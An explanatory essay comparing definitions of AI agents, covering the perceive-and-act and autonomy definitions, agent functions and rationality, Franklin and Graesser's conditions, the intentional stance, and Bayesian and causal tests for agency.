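# Definitions of autonomous AI agents: acting without human intervention and perceiving and acting

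## What the word agent means and which systems are being compared

In artificial intelligence (AI), an agent is roughly a system that does things in some setting, such as a room, a warehouse or the files on a computer. Computer scientists have used the word since the 1970s without settling on a stricter meaning. *Agentic AI* (Darous, 2026), an overview for the French data protection authority CNIL, reports that web searches for "AI agent" began to climb steeply in November 2024. Companies now sell agents that shop, answer customers and write software. Most of these products run on large language models, programs that learn statistical patterns from huge amounts of text and then produce text of their own.

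### Two ordinary senses

English speakers use "agent" to mean either anyone or anything that acts, such as a cleaning agent, or a representative, such as an estate agent who acts for a seller with the seller's permission. Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, collected ten definitions of agents from researchers and companies and concluded that all of them seemed to derive from one or both of these uses. They took acting as the basic notion because a representative has to act in order to represent anyone.

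The Latin root *agere*, "to do or to drive", supports that choice. In this sense, anything that does anything is an agent, as *Validity Is What You Need* (Benthall and Clark, 2025) points out. The representative sense, which comes from law and economics, is far more demanding. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (Desai and Riedl, 2025) takes the legal test from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a standard summary of American common law. One person, the principal, agrees that another person, the agent, will act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, and the agent consents. The agent then owes duties of loyalty and care and has the power to bind the principal to a contract. But according to a comment in the *Restatement*, cited in Noam Kolt's *Governing AI Agents* (2025), a computer program can be neither a principal nor an agent at common law.

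Writers who define AI agents nevertheless draw on both senses, often without saying which one they mean. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026) compares the definitions of two leading companies. OpenAI defines agents as "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", which refers to a person the system serves. Anthropic defines them as systems in which a language model directs its own process and tool use, without mentioning such a person.

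There is a good case for leaving authority out of the definition of an agent. If someone copies a travel-booking program from one customer's laptop to another's, the program works for a different person, though nothing inside it has changed. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) includes goals, memory and a component that generates the system's policy for acting in its definition, but deliberately omits authority because it treats authority as belonging to the relationship between an agent and its principal.

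### The two rival definitions

Most of the dispute in AI concerns the acting sense, and two definitions of it compete.

- **The perceive-and-act definition:** an agent is anything that senses its environment and acts on it, a wording that goes back to Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook of 1995.
- **The autonomy definition:** an agent is a system that acts without human intervention, meaning that no person has to start, approve or correct each step.

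"Environment" here means whatever a system takes input from and can affect, physical or digital, and a percept is a single piece of that input. The perceive-and-act definition classifies a system by how it connects to its environment, while the autonomy definition classifies it by what people do while it runs. Many published definitions combine the two. Some authors use "autonomy" to mean the ability to set or change one's own goals, which is called goal autonomy below to distinguish it from autonomy from human intervention.

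### Models, systems and the action loop

Definitions of AI agents need to separate models from systems, which everyday talk about AI mixes up. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, screened 896 academic papers and more than 80 official and technical documents, and found the boundary between "model" and "system" badly blurred. For today's neural networks, they propose that a model consists of its architecture and its trained parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. A system consists of the model plus other components, including an interface that handles inputs and outputs. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) gives GPT-5 as an example of a model, which processes text, images and audio, and ChatGPT as an example of a system, which combines several models with a chat window, web access and links to other applications.

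The distinction affects what can count as an agent, because a model alone only turns inputs into outputs. Sun and colleagues give the example of a game-playing program, in which the model produces a probability for each possible move and the software around it makes the move. They conclude that the system, rather than the model, has the capacity to act. They criticise a 2022 framework from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) for describing models as interacting with environments. Their reading seems right as a matter of engineering, though people will no doubt keep describing models as taking actions such as sending emails.

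*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the mechanism that lets a language model take actions such as sending an email or editing a file. Its example is Codex CLI, OpenAI's coding agent for a user's own computer. The software around the model, which Bolin calls the harness and others call scaffolding, first assembles a prompt, which is the whole input the model receives. The prompt contains the user's request, standing instructions from the developer, a description of the user's working folder, and a list of the available tools, each with its name and the details it requires.

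The model then produces either a message for the user or a tool call, which is output that names an operation for the software to carry out. Suppose the user has asked for a diagram in a project's README file, the page that introduces the project. The model might first call the command line to print the README. The harness runs the command, adds the file's text to the end of the prompt, and sends the lengthened prompt back to the model. The model might then make a tool call that edits the file. This cycle, in which a model chooses an action, software executes it, and the result becomes part of the next input, is the action loop. It stops when the model produces a message for the user and no further tool call. Bolin notes that the loop may have repeated hundreds of times by then for a single request.

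Codex sends the entire conversation to the model with each request, so the running record of the task is kept in the harness, not in the model. Every model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so Codex replaces the record with a shorter substitute when it grows too long. The harness also holds the settings for which folders the agent may change and when it must ask the user before running a command. The same model can therefore run under close human supervision or almost none, depending on these settings.

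### Five machines

Five machines make useful test cases because they differ in their inputs, their outputs and how much people do in between.

A household thermostat measures room temperature and switches the heating on below a set point and off above it. A person chooses the set point and may not touch the device again for months. The heating warms the air, which changes the thermostat's next reading. Franklin and Graesser describe the device as having one or two senses, a single action and an absurdly simple control structure.

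Franklin and Graesser use a payroll program as their stock example of ordinary software. Once a month, the program reads a table of employees, salaries, hours and tax details, works out what the company owes each person, writes out the payments and stops. They note that a clerk may start the program by hand or it may start itself on a certain day of the month, a difference that matters for the autonomy definition.

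A predictive tool is a system that produces a score, class or forecast for a person or another system to use. One example is a credit-scoring model that a bank uses to decide on loans. A statistician or a learning algorithm fits the model to the records of earlier borrowers. The bank then enters facts about an applicant, such as income, existing debts and past missed payments, and the model returns a number estimating how likely the applicant is to repay. A loan officer uses this number to approve or refuse the loan, or a separate program does so by comparing it with a cut-off. The model gets no data on what happens to the applicant afterwards unless the bank retrains it on new records.

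The first public version of ChatGPT serves here as the example of a chatbot without tools. OpenAI released it in November 2022, and Darous notes that it consisted solely of a generative language model, which produces new text in answer to a prompt. The prompt included the earlier part of the conversation, so a reply could take up something the user had written several messages before. The chatbot could draft an email, but it could not send it or look anything up. OpenAI added web browsing in March 2023 and a standard way to connect outside applications in June 2025, so today's ChatGPT is no longer a chatbot without tools.

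A coding agent is a language model inside an action loop of the kind Bolin describes. A programmer gives it a goal in a sentence or two, such as stopping a website from logging its users out. The agent searches the project's files, edits some of them, runs the project's automatic tests, reads the error messages and edits again, and it may continue for hours. Its main product is often the changed code on the programmer's machine, along with a final message saying the work is finished. Depending on the settings, the programmer approves individual commands or looks only at the result. Coding agents are in heavy use. Desai and Riedl cite Anthropic's figure that by May 2026 its Claude models had written more than 80 per cent of the code entering the company's codebase.

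### Why the definition matters

The number of AI agents that exist depends on what counts as one. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) considered 95 candidate products for *The 2025 AI Agent Index* and included 30. To qualify as an agent, a system had to be able to, among other things, reliably make at least three tool calls on its own and change things on a computer as well as converse. AIAgentsList.com, a public directory they consulted, has more than 600 entries. The two figures are not strictly comparable, because the index also screened for popularity, developer size and ease of use. But the index's scope also ruled out some products, such as GitHub Copilot, a widely used coding assistant, because it covered only general-purpose agents.

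The European Union's AI Act does not define "agent". *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) interprets this as a deliberate choice by the legislature to regulate AI systems whatever their design, and concludes that an AI agent meets every element of the Act's definition of an AI system. A European company therefore cannot escape the Act by not calling its product an agent. The distinction between model and system matters more in practice, because the Act places different duties on providers of models and providers of systems.

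Courts have had to use the same vocabulary to assign blame. In 2022 an Air Canada chatbot gave a customer wrong information about a discount, and the airline refused to honour it. Desai and Riedl recount that the airline told a Canadian tribunal it was not liable for information from "one of its agents, servants, or representatives", and suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. The tribunal rejected the argument, which used "agent" in the sense of a representative even though the chatbot had only given a wrong answer. Sun and colleagues discuss a Chinese case in which the court convicted the developers of the companion app AlienChat of producing obscene material. The court placed the fault with the system's developer rather than the underlying model, because components the developer had added had elicited the content.

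### A diluted term

Researchers have long disagreed about what "agent" means, and some think the disagreement has become harmful. Bent (2025), in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*, points to two papers from the same conference. In one, the "agents" were language models arranged in a hierarchy to make medical decisions, and in the other they were programs that learned to play hide-and-seek by trial and error. Bent argues that tests of "agents" cannot be compared when the word covers both, and that the confusion spreads from research into journalism and then into policy.

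Bent proposes that, to qualify as an agent, a system must have a measurable and lasting effect on its environment, pursue goals through several steps that it adapts to circumstances, and keep a record of the state of its environment from one interaction to the next. Systems that qualify then receive a grade (threshold, intermediate or advanced) on each of five dimensions: interaction with the environment, complexity of goals, coherence over time, learning and autonomy. Bent grants that a loose definition leaves researchers free to explore, but argues that it now does more harm than good.

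The grades look more useful than the entry test. Bent concedes that recommendation systems, such as film recommenders, can pass or fail the test depending on how they are built, so two people could apply it carefully and still disagree. A year after the proposal, Lassiter and Bent still found no widely accepted definition, and Darous reports that the OECD's *The agentic AI landscape and its conceptual foundations*, from February 2026, lists around ten.

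## An agent as anything that perceives and acts

Probably the most widely taught definition of an agent comes from the textbook *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*. Franklin and Graesser report that 200 colleges and universities were using it in 1995, the year it appeared. At the start of its second chapter, *Intelligent Agents*, Russell and Norvig (1995) call an agent "anything that can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors" and acting on that environment through effectors. A person's sensors include eyes and ears, and their effectors include hands, legs and a mouth. A robot has cameras and range finders as sensors and motors as effectors.

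Later editions of the textbook replaced "effectors" with "actuators". *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) compares the 1995 and 2020 wordings and shows little other change. The textbook's description of software agents changed more. In 1995 it was one line, with encoded bit strings as both percepts and actions. A later edition of *Intelligent Agents* gives a fuller description that today's coding agents easily fit: software agents receive keystrokes, file contents and network packets as inputs, and act by displaying things on a screen, writing files and sending packets.

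The words "can be viewed as" make the definition very broad, because a system qualifies if someone could describe it in these terms, whatever goes on inside it. Russell and Subramanian defend this approach in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, their more mathematical 1995 paper. They care primarily about what an agent does, not how it thinks or "whether it thinks at all". This lets researchers treat planning and reasoning as means of acting well, which may or may not be needed. It is also compatible with the view, held by the roboticist Rodney Brooks among others, that machines could act well without either, and it gives designers more freedom in dividing a system into parts.

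Russell and Norvig's definition does not mention human supervision. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, list it first in a table of seven key definitions and describe autonomy as a key property of all seven. This overstates what Russell and Norvig's definition requires, because a coding agent whose user approves every command still perceives and acts when it reads and changes files.

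### The agent function and the agent program

If only inputs and outputs matter, a list of what the agent does in response to each possible input describes its behaviour completely. The relevant input is the percept sequence, meaning everything the agent has perceived so far, because an agent may respond to something it noticed ten steps ago. Write P for the set of possible percepts, P* for the set of all finite sequences of them, and A for the set of possible actions. The agent function is then

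f: P* → A

which means that f assigns one action to every percept sequence. (An agent that partly acts at random needs a probability for each action instead.) The action may depend on anything the agent has perceived, but on nothing it has not. Russell and Subramanian use the letter O for percepts and allow a "null" action for moments when the agent is still working out what to do.

They also define the other half of the arrangement. An environment has a set of possible states, a starting state and two rules. One rule, here called g, gives the next state from the present state and the agent's action. The other, h, gives the percept that the agent receives in each state, which may reveal only part of what is there. With s for states, p for percepts and a for actions, a single step at time t runs as follows:

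- percept: p(t) = h(s(t))
- action: a(t) = f(p(0), …, p(t))
- next state: s(t+1) = g(s(t), a(t))

The environment and the agent function together determine the whole history. Russell and Subramanian assume for simplicity that time moves in steps and that chance plays no part, but say that none of their results depends much on either.

Russell and Norvig's standard illustration, in the later edition of *Intelligent Agents*, is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, A and B. The machine perceives which square it is on and whether there is dirt there. It can move left, move right, suck up dirt or do nothing. One simple agent function is to suck if the present square is dirty and otherwise to move to the other square. The table of that function begins like this:

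| Percept sequence | Action |
|---|---|
| A clean | Right |
| A dirty | Suck |
| B clean | Left |
| B dirty | Suck |
| A clean, then A clean | Right |
| A clean, then A dirty | Suck |
| … | … |

The last two sequences never occur if the machine works properly, since it moves to B after finding A clean. The table still has to cover them, because a function from P* gives an action for every sequence, including those that would occur only if a wheel jammed.

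Such tables quickly become enormous. With four possible percepts there are 4 sequences of length one, 16 of length two and 64 of length three, and a table covering the first ten steps has 1,398,100 rows. For chess, Russell and Norvig put the number of entries at about 35 to the power of 100. Because writing out these tables is impractical, the textbook separates the agent function, an abstract mathematical description of behaviour, from the agent program, the code that runs on a physical device and produces that behaviour. For the vacuum cleaner, a one-line program ("if dirty, suck; otherwise move to the other square") produces the same behaviour as the infinite table. The 1995 edition uses the example of a calculator's square-root key, where a few lines of code replace an endless list of numbers and their roots.

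Quite different programs can compute the same agent function, and an observer who saw only their inputs and outputs could not tell them apart. The function takes the whole history of percepts as input, while a program receives one percept at a time and has to store whatever it will need later. Russell and Norvig remark that in complicated settings an agent cannot store everything. The coding agent Codex comes unusually close to the mathematical definition because it resends the whole record of the task to its model before each action, until it has to shorten the record.

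Some agent functions cannot be carried out in time by any program on a given machine. Russell and Subramanian give the example of tournament chess on an ordinary personal computer. One function always picks the move with the best prospects, but a program that searched every line of play to the end to find that move would run out of time, so its behaviour would differ from the function. They therefore define a set of feasible agent functions for each machine, containing only those that some program can carry out on it in time.

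### What makes an agent rational

This definition doesn't distinguish a good vacuum cleaner from a useless one, so Russell and Norvig add a performance measure, an external standard that scores the states the environment passes through. A rational agent always chooses, from the actions available to it, the one with the highest expected score, given everything it has perceived so far and whatever knowledge its designer built in. A rational action can still turn out badly through bad luck. In the textbook's example, a person who crosses an empty street and is killed by a cargo door falling from an airliner has acted rationally.

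In Russell and Subramanian's notation, a utility function U gives a number to every possible history of the environment. The value of an agent function f in an environment E is the number that U gives to the history f produces there:

V(f, E) = U(effects(f, E))

If the designer does not know which environment the agent will face, V becomes an average over the possible environments, weighted by their probabilities. A perfectly rational agent has the function with the highest V. The paper instead proposes bounded optimality, in which the agent has the program with the highest V among those its machine can run.

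In the two-square world, whether an agent is rational depends on the measure. Suppose the machine earns one point for each clean square at each of 1,000 steps, clean squares stay clean, and the machine knows the layout but not where the dirt is. Russell and Norvig state that the simple agent in the table is then rational, since no other agent can expect to do better. If it starts on A with both squares dirty, it sucks, moves and sucks again, so both squares are clean from the third step on. Counting the clean squares after each action, it scores 1,998, the highest possible score. But it then moves back and forth until the end. If the designer subtracts a point for every move, its 998 moves reduce its score to 1,000, while an agent that stopped once both squares were clean would score 1,997.

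To stop at the right moment, the agent has to remember that it has already cleaned A. If "B clean" is its first percept, it should go and check A. If the same percept arrives after "A dirty", "A clean" and "B dirty", it should do nothing. This is why f takes the whole sequence of percepts and not only the latest one.

A performance measure can also reward the wrong behaviour. If the designer counts the dirt collected, a rational agent can raise its score by cleaning the floor, dumping the dirt out and cleaning it up again. The textbook therefore advises scoring the desired state of the environment, such as a clean floor, rather than the behaviour expected to produce it.

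An agent does not have to be rational. A vacuum cleaner that sits in a dirty corner for all 1,000 steps is still an agent, though it scores badly. An agent also does not need to contain the performance measure in any form. Russell and Norvig say that goals "simply describe the performance measure" by which someone will judge the design. They treat autonomy, by which they mean relying on experience instead of built-in knowledge, as a separate matter.

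### The objection that every program is an agent

Franklin and Graesser wrote their 1996 paper partly because of a conversation they kept having. They would tell a colleague that they worked on autonomous agents, and the colleague would reply that agents sounded just like computer programs. On Russell and Norvig's definition they thought the colleague had a point. With one unstated step filled in, their argument runs:

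1. An environment is whatever provides a system with input and receives its output.
2. Receiving input is sensing.
3. Producing output is acting.
4. Every program receives input and produces output.
5. Therefore every program senses an environment and acts on it, and so is an agent.

The argument depends on an unstated claim that every program has input and output. This is not quite true, because a program can run without input. But the exception does not help the definition much, because Russell and Norvig's 1995 chapter accepts even a clock, which takes in nothing from outside, as "a kind of degenerate agent" whose percept sequence is empty.

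Russell and Norvig could not easily deny that reading a table of salaries is sensing, or that printing a payslip is acting. Their chapter counts as agents programs whose entire environment is typed input and characters on a screen. They expect some readers to object that this is not a real environment, and they reply that what matters is complexity, since real environments can be very simple and artificial ones very complex. Their list of agents includes a system that takes in satellite images and prints a category for each scene. By that standard, a payroll program is an agent, and so are a credit-scoring model and a chatbot without tools. Franklin and Graesser concluded that anyone who wants a useful contrast between agents and programs has to restrict what counts as an environment, as sensing or as acting.

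### The textbook's reply

Russell and Norvig published a reply before the objection appeared. They wrote in 1995 that the notion of an agent is "a tool for analyzing systems" and does not divide the world into agents and non-agents. They gave the example of the clock, which shows the wrong time if its owner flies from California to Australia. The clock is still doing the right thing given what it can perceive, because it has no way of perceiving the journey.

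The later edition of *Intelligent Agents* replaces the clock with a pocket calculator. One could describe the calculator as an agent that perceives "2 + 2 =" and chooses the action of displaying "4", but this "would hardly aid our understanding of the calculator". On this view, all engineering designs things that interact with the world, and AI deals with the end of the range where those things have a lot of computing power and the task requires difficult decisions. I2AI's *Environments & Agents*, a set of university course notes, quotes the passage from a 2022 printing.

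On this reply, the objection's conclusion is true but harmless. That seems right for an engineer. In the textbook's method, designers list a program's performance measure, environment, actuators and sensors before writing it. For an automated taxi, the list helps by showing that speed, safety and profit are different aims that the designer will have to trade off. For a payroll program, the list adds nothing to an ordinary specification, but the designer loses nothing by calling that program an agent too.

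The definition is less useful to people who need to sort systems. Because it admits a pocket calculator, it does not help people compiling an index of AI agents decide which products to include. They could use the remark about computing power and difficult decisions as a test, but Russell and Norvig do not say how much of either is enough.

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) takes the textbook's attitude further, arguing that nobody can say whether a thermostat is an agent without first making several choices. An observer must decide where the thermostat ends and its surroundings begin, which causes to consider, which goals count as meaningful, and which changes in behaviour count as adapting. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have the "goal" of doing so, and a rock could have the goal of rolling downhill. The paper calls these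 choices arbitrary and refers to them together as a "reference frame". It acknowledges that its argument is purely philosophical and leaves a formal proof for later.

"Arbitrary" may be too strong. Two people can disagree about whether the boiler is part of the thermostat, but once they settle that, they can measure whether the device's output changes its later readings. Franklin and Graesser built their own definition around this kind of fact.

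### Franklin and Graesser's repair

Before proposing their own definition, Franklin and Graesser reviewed others, usually asking whether a payroll program would qualify. Pattie Maes of MIT required a complex, changing environment and a set of goals, and they were not sure that this ruled out a payroll program. IBM required "some degree of independence or autonomy", which a payroll program that started itself might have. Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings listed four properties: acting without direct human intervention, communicating with other agents, responding promptly to changes and taking the initiative. Franklin and Graesser wondered whether a payroll program with a graphical interface and a primitive language for communication would meet these requirements.

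Other definitions excluded too much. MIT's SodaBot project defined agents as programs that hold dialogues and negotiate the transfer of information, which would have ruled out almost all standard programs. José Brustoloni's definition required agents to act in the real world, which ruled out software altogether. Franklin and Graesser suspected that each definition had grown out of the examples its writer had in mind, and said that their own certainly had.

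Their examples were people, most animals, some mobile robots, certain programs that live in operating systems and networks, and the simulated creatures of artificial-life research. From what these have in common they drew a definition of an "autonomous agent" as a system that is part of an environment, senses it and acts on it. Such a system also meets three conditions that Russell and Norvig do not impose:

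- Its actions affect what it senses later.
- It acts over a period of time, not just once.
- It acts in pursuit of its own agenda.

An agenda can count as an agent's "own" even if it consists of drives that evolved, as in animals, or of goals that somebody else designed into it, as in software.

One of Franklin and Graesser's examples was Sumpy, a program that moved through a Unix file system, compressing and backing up files, and went to sleep when the computer was busy. Sumpy ran continuously, and its changes to the files affected what it found later. The table below applies the three conditions to their borderline cases and to a present-day coding agent. Designed-in goals count as an agenda in the table, as they do for Franklin and Graesser.

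| System | Do its actions affect its later input? | Does it act over time? | Does it have an agenda? | Agent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll program | Not normally | No | Yes | No |
| Thermostat | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Spell checker run on a finished text | Not normally | No | Yes | Typically not |
| Spell checker that corrects during typing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Quite possibly |
| Coding agent | Yes | Yes, until the task ends | Yes | Yes |

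The payroll program fails both conditions. Its payments move money from one account to another, but they normally don't affect the next month's table of employees and hours. In the notation above, its action changes the state s without changing any later percept p. It also runs once and then, in Franklin and Graesser's phrase, "goes into a coma" until someone calls it again. They thought that one or both of these conditions would exclude most ordinary programs, however broadly one defined the environment.

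A thermostat meets every condition of Franklin and Graesser's definition, since the heating it controls changes its next reading and it works towards its set temperature all day. They anticipated this, writing that "strange things sometimes happen at the extremes," and accepted that thermostats and bacteria are agents.

Spell checkers show that a program's task does not decide whether it is an agent. A checker that goes through a finished letter, marks the mistakes and stops is not an agent, like the payroll program. Franklin and Graesser say that a checker that watches a person type and corrects each word as it comes "might well be an agent", even if it uses the same dictionary, because it changes the text that it goes on reading.

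Franklin and Graesser's definition also makes agency depend on the environment. A robot whose only sensors are cameras stops being an agent in a completely dark room. Russell and Norvig's wording is more permissive. As Franklin and Graesser read it, there only has to be some environment in which the system could sense and act.

### How well the repair works

The 1996 definition answers the objection. It excludes calculators and most programs that run once and stop, and an engineer can usually establish this without any theory of minds. Its requirement that actions affect later input has also lasted. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of systems built on language models, defines an agent as a system that maintains a closed loop with its environment in pursuit of a goal. This excludes single calls to a model and fixed scripts that do not revise their behaviour when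 their observations change. The survey's definition is close to the 1996 definition, but it also requires the system to use the feedback.

The boundary is less firm than the payroll example suggests. Suppose the program keeps a running total of each employee's pay for the year and uses it to work out the next month's tax, so that its output becomes part of its later input. Suppose it also stays in the computer's memory, waiting as a thermostat does, and starts itself on the last working day of each month. Franklin and Graesser used a self-starting payroll program as an objection to IBM's definition but did not return to it when they gave their own. With both changes, the program appears to meet all three of their conditions, although the accounts staff would hardly notice a difference. Their qualifier "normally" allows for many cases like this one.

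The thermostat has attracted more criticism. *AI Agents That Matter* (2024) observes that it would count as an agent under the traditional definition, whereas people who work with language models now use the word more narrowly. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* (2026) holds that most people would not call it a true agent, because it merely reacts and has no internal means of weighing alternatives. On its own, this appeal to intuition is weak support, but *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (2025) makes a similar point more precisely. It requires a system to generate actions towards an objective, to have a model of their outcomes and to adapt. A thermostat meets the first requirement only reactively, and it has no outcome model of its own because the physics of heating is only implicit in its design.

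Franklin and Graesser conceded that their class of agents was too large to be useful on its own. They meant it as a base to which others would add properties such as learning, mobility or communication to define narrower classes. Under this scheme, a thermostat is an agent that does not learn, and people who want to talk about learning agents can say so. The scheme is sensible, but it did not catch on in ordinary usage. People who say "AI agent" today usually mean one of the narrower classes and seldom specify which.

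Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde make a more basic complaint in *Defining Agency* (2009). They quote both definitions along with several others, and object that most rely on undefined words such as "sensing", "action" and "goal". A definition that uses "action" cannot explain what an agent is to someone who does not already know what an action is. The three propose that an agent must distinguish itself from its surroundings, be the active source of what it does, and regulate its activity by norms it generates itself. A person with Parkinson's disease is the source of their tremor, but it serves none of their norms, so it is not an action. A bacterium swimming towards food meets the conditions, because it has to feed to go on existing.

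Requiring an agent to maintain itself and have goals that originate within it separates the bacterium from the thermostat, which Franklin and Graesser had grouped together. A thermostat does nothing to keep itself in existence, and a person chooses its set point. But a coding agent also gets its goal from a programmer and does not maintain itself, so the same test would exclude it and very likely every other AI agent now on sale. Franklin and Graesser avoid that result by counting designed-in goals as a system's own agenda. But every program, including a payroll program, has some purpose that its designer gave it. The agenda condition as they interpret it therefore excludes almost nothing, and nearly everything their definition rules out fails the feedback or time conditions.

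## Goals as the mark of an agent

Franklin and Graesser let a program's agenda come from its designer's intentions. A stricter condition would require the machine's own behaviour to be goal-directed. Behaviour is goal-directed if it is best explained as the pursuit of some outcome, and the usual sign is that it changes when the way to that outcome changes. For example, a dog will walk round a chair to reach its bowl, while a ball rolling towards the bowl will stop at the chair. Several researchers have tried to base a test for machines on this contrast, but their tests give different results even for a device as simple as a thermostat.

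### The intentional stance

Most of these attempts start from the work of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. His *Intentional Systems* (1971) describes systems that people can explain by their beliefs and desires, and *True Believers* (1981) develops the idea. Dennett distinguishes three ways of predicting what a thing will do. From the physical stance, one uses its material and the laws of physics, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. From the design stance, one ignores the material and assumes that the thing will do what it was designed to do. Almost anyone can predict when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. From the intentional stance, one treats the thing as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want in its situation, and predicts that it will act to get what it wants.

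According to Dennett, anything whose behaviour the intentional stance predicts "reliably and voluminously" really has beliefs and desires. A chess computer won't take a knight if it "knows" that this would lead to losing a rook. A thermostat turns off the boiler once it "comes to believe" that the room has reached the desired temperature. Dennett says the stance also works for clams, for apple trees that are cautious about concluding that spring has come, and even for lightning, which "wants" to find the best way to ground.

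If this is all it takes to have a goal, a goal condition excludes very little. *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026), a paper on language models, objects instead that the intentional stance explains how people model a system's behaviour but does not establish that the system has intentions of its own. *A Quantifiable Information-Processing Hierarchy Provides a Necessary Condition for Detecting Agency* adds that the reasoning is circular, because if behaviour is the only evidence of agency, it in effect becomes the definition of agency, however different the processes behind it. These objections matter most when moral responsibility is at stake. Someone who only wants to classify machines may not need to show that they have intentions of their own, but still needs a reason for drawing the line in a particular place.

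In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, Jonathan Bennett (1993) proposed a "unity condition", under which we should explain behaviour by goals only if doing so groups together episodes that otherwise have nothing in common. Suppose a sea creature waves its tentacles and brings them to its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical in the water. The same stimulus always produces the same movement, so saying that the creature wants food adds nothing. Now suppose another animal gets food in many ways, in response to many different cues. These movements have in common only that they tend to bring it food, so explaining them by that goal meets Bennett's condition.

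The thermostat is like the sea creature because a reading below the set point always closes the same switch. But a coding agent trying to stop a website from logging its users out may search files, change a setting, rewrite a function and run tests, and only the goal connects these steps. Bennett says the condition concerns the complexity of behaviour, not the difference between animals and artefacts. The condition is also a matter of degree, though some things do not meet it at all.

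### Agents compared with devices

Dennett did not formally specify how well the intentional stance has to predict behaviour. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) turned the question into a calculation that compares two descriptions of the same behaviour. A device description is a rule for turning inputs into outputs. An agent description gives a goal and leaves the observer to work out which actions would serve it.

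A falling stone is easier to describe as a device than as an agent, because saying that it "wants" to reach the ground still leaves its parabolic path to be explained. AlphaGo, DeepMind's go-playing program, contains a neural network that can play well without looking ahead. Describing this network as a device would take an enormous list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas "it wants to win at go" is short. The thermostat is a borderline case, because the device description, "if the temperature is below the set point, start heating", is about as simple as the agent description, "keep the temperature close to the set point".

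The observer starts by giving the two kinds of description equal probability and then watches the system. Write M(device) for the probability that the device descriptions, taken together, assign to the outputs the system actually produced, and M(agent) for the probability that the agent descriptions assign to them. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising probabilities in the light of evidence, then gives

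P(agent, given the behaviour) = M(agent) / (M(device) + M(agent))

In the most general version of the theory, a description's starting weight halves with every extra bit needed to write it down, so long lists of special rules start with very little weight.

Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. The device descriptions could use only the triangle's last move and what was in front of it. The agent descriptions could use any of the four balloons as the goal and allowed for some mistakes. When the triangle ran in circles for 25 steps, the odds were hundreds of millions to one in favour of "device". When it went straight to the magenta balloon, the odds were more than 900 to one in favour of "agent". "Agent" was also more probable when the triangle took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away. After 100 random moves,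 neither description explained much, and "device" had a probability of 0.92.

Whether a system is better described as an agent or a device depends on which goals the observer considers. In one run, the triangle headed for one balloon and then turned towards another. "Agent" fitted much better if the observer allowed for a change of goal, but "device" fitted better if the observer assumed a single goal. In another run, the triangle turned whenever it met a wall, and "device" fitted better. But avoiding walls was not among the four candidate goals, so no agent description could include it. Orseau and colleagues accept this dependence and call the resulting probability subjective.

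Other proposals change what the observer measures. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024) scores a system by how accurately one can predict its choices from a given utility function while making as few other assumptions as possible. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) instead tests whether the system's physical workings are consistent with its having beliefs about what it cannot see and acting optimally on them.

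### The causal test

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent as a system that would adapt its policy, the rule by which it chooses actions, if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A firm, for example, would probably change its prices if it knew that customers had become more sensitive to price. The method of Orseau and colleagues is based only on what a system actually does, so it might count a rock as an agent if the rock happened to fit a pipe exactly and blocked the water as well as any agent could. *Discovering Agents* also takes into account what the system would do if things were different, which excludes the rock because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

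Their main example is a mouse in the middle of a row of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it slips the opposite way with probability 0.25. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, and if it chooses left, its chance is 0.30. A mouse that wants cheese therefore chooses right. If someone moved the cheese so that it was usually on the left, or made the ice so slippery that the mouse usually slipped, left would be the better choice.

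The test uses such changes to draw a graph of causes:

1. The experimenter lists the variables, which here are the mouse's choice, its position and whether it gets the cheese.
2. Each variable receives a "mechanism", meaning the rule that links it to its causes. For the position this is the chance of slipping, for the cheese it is where the cheese tends to be, and for the choice it is the mouse's decision rule.
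3. The experimenter changes one mechanism at a time, keeping the others fixed except the one whose response is in question. An arrow goes into the graph wherever that mechanism responds. The mouse's decision rule responds both to the ice and to the location of the cheese.
4. The experimenter breaks the link between the mouse's choice and its position. If the decision rule stops responding, the mouse had been adapting because of what its choice would bring about.
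5. The experimenter breaks the links leading out of each other variable. Once position no longer affects whether the mouse gets the cheese, the mouse stops responding to the ice, so position was only a means. Nothing lies beyond the cheese, so the response to the cheese remains.

If an arrow disappears in step 4 but remains after step 5, it runs from a goal to a decision, and a decision implies an agent. The changes must last for many trials so that the mouse can learn about them.

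For a thermostat, the variables are the switch, the room temperature and how close the temperature is to the set point. Suppose someone replaces the heater with a cooler that runs off the same switch. The thermostat still turns the machine on when the room is cold, and the room gets colder. Its rule does not change in response to the swap, so no arrow leads to the rule, and the thermostat is not an agent.

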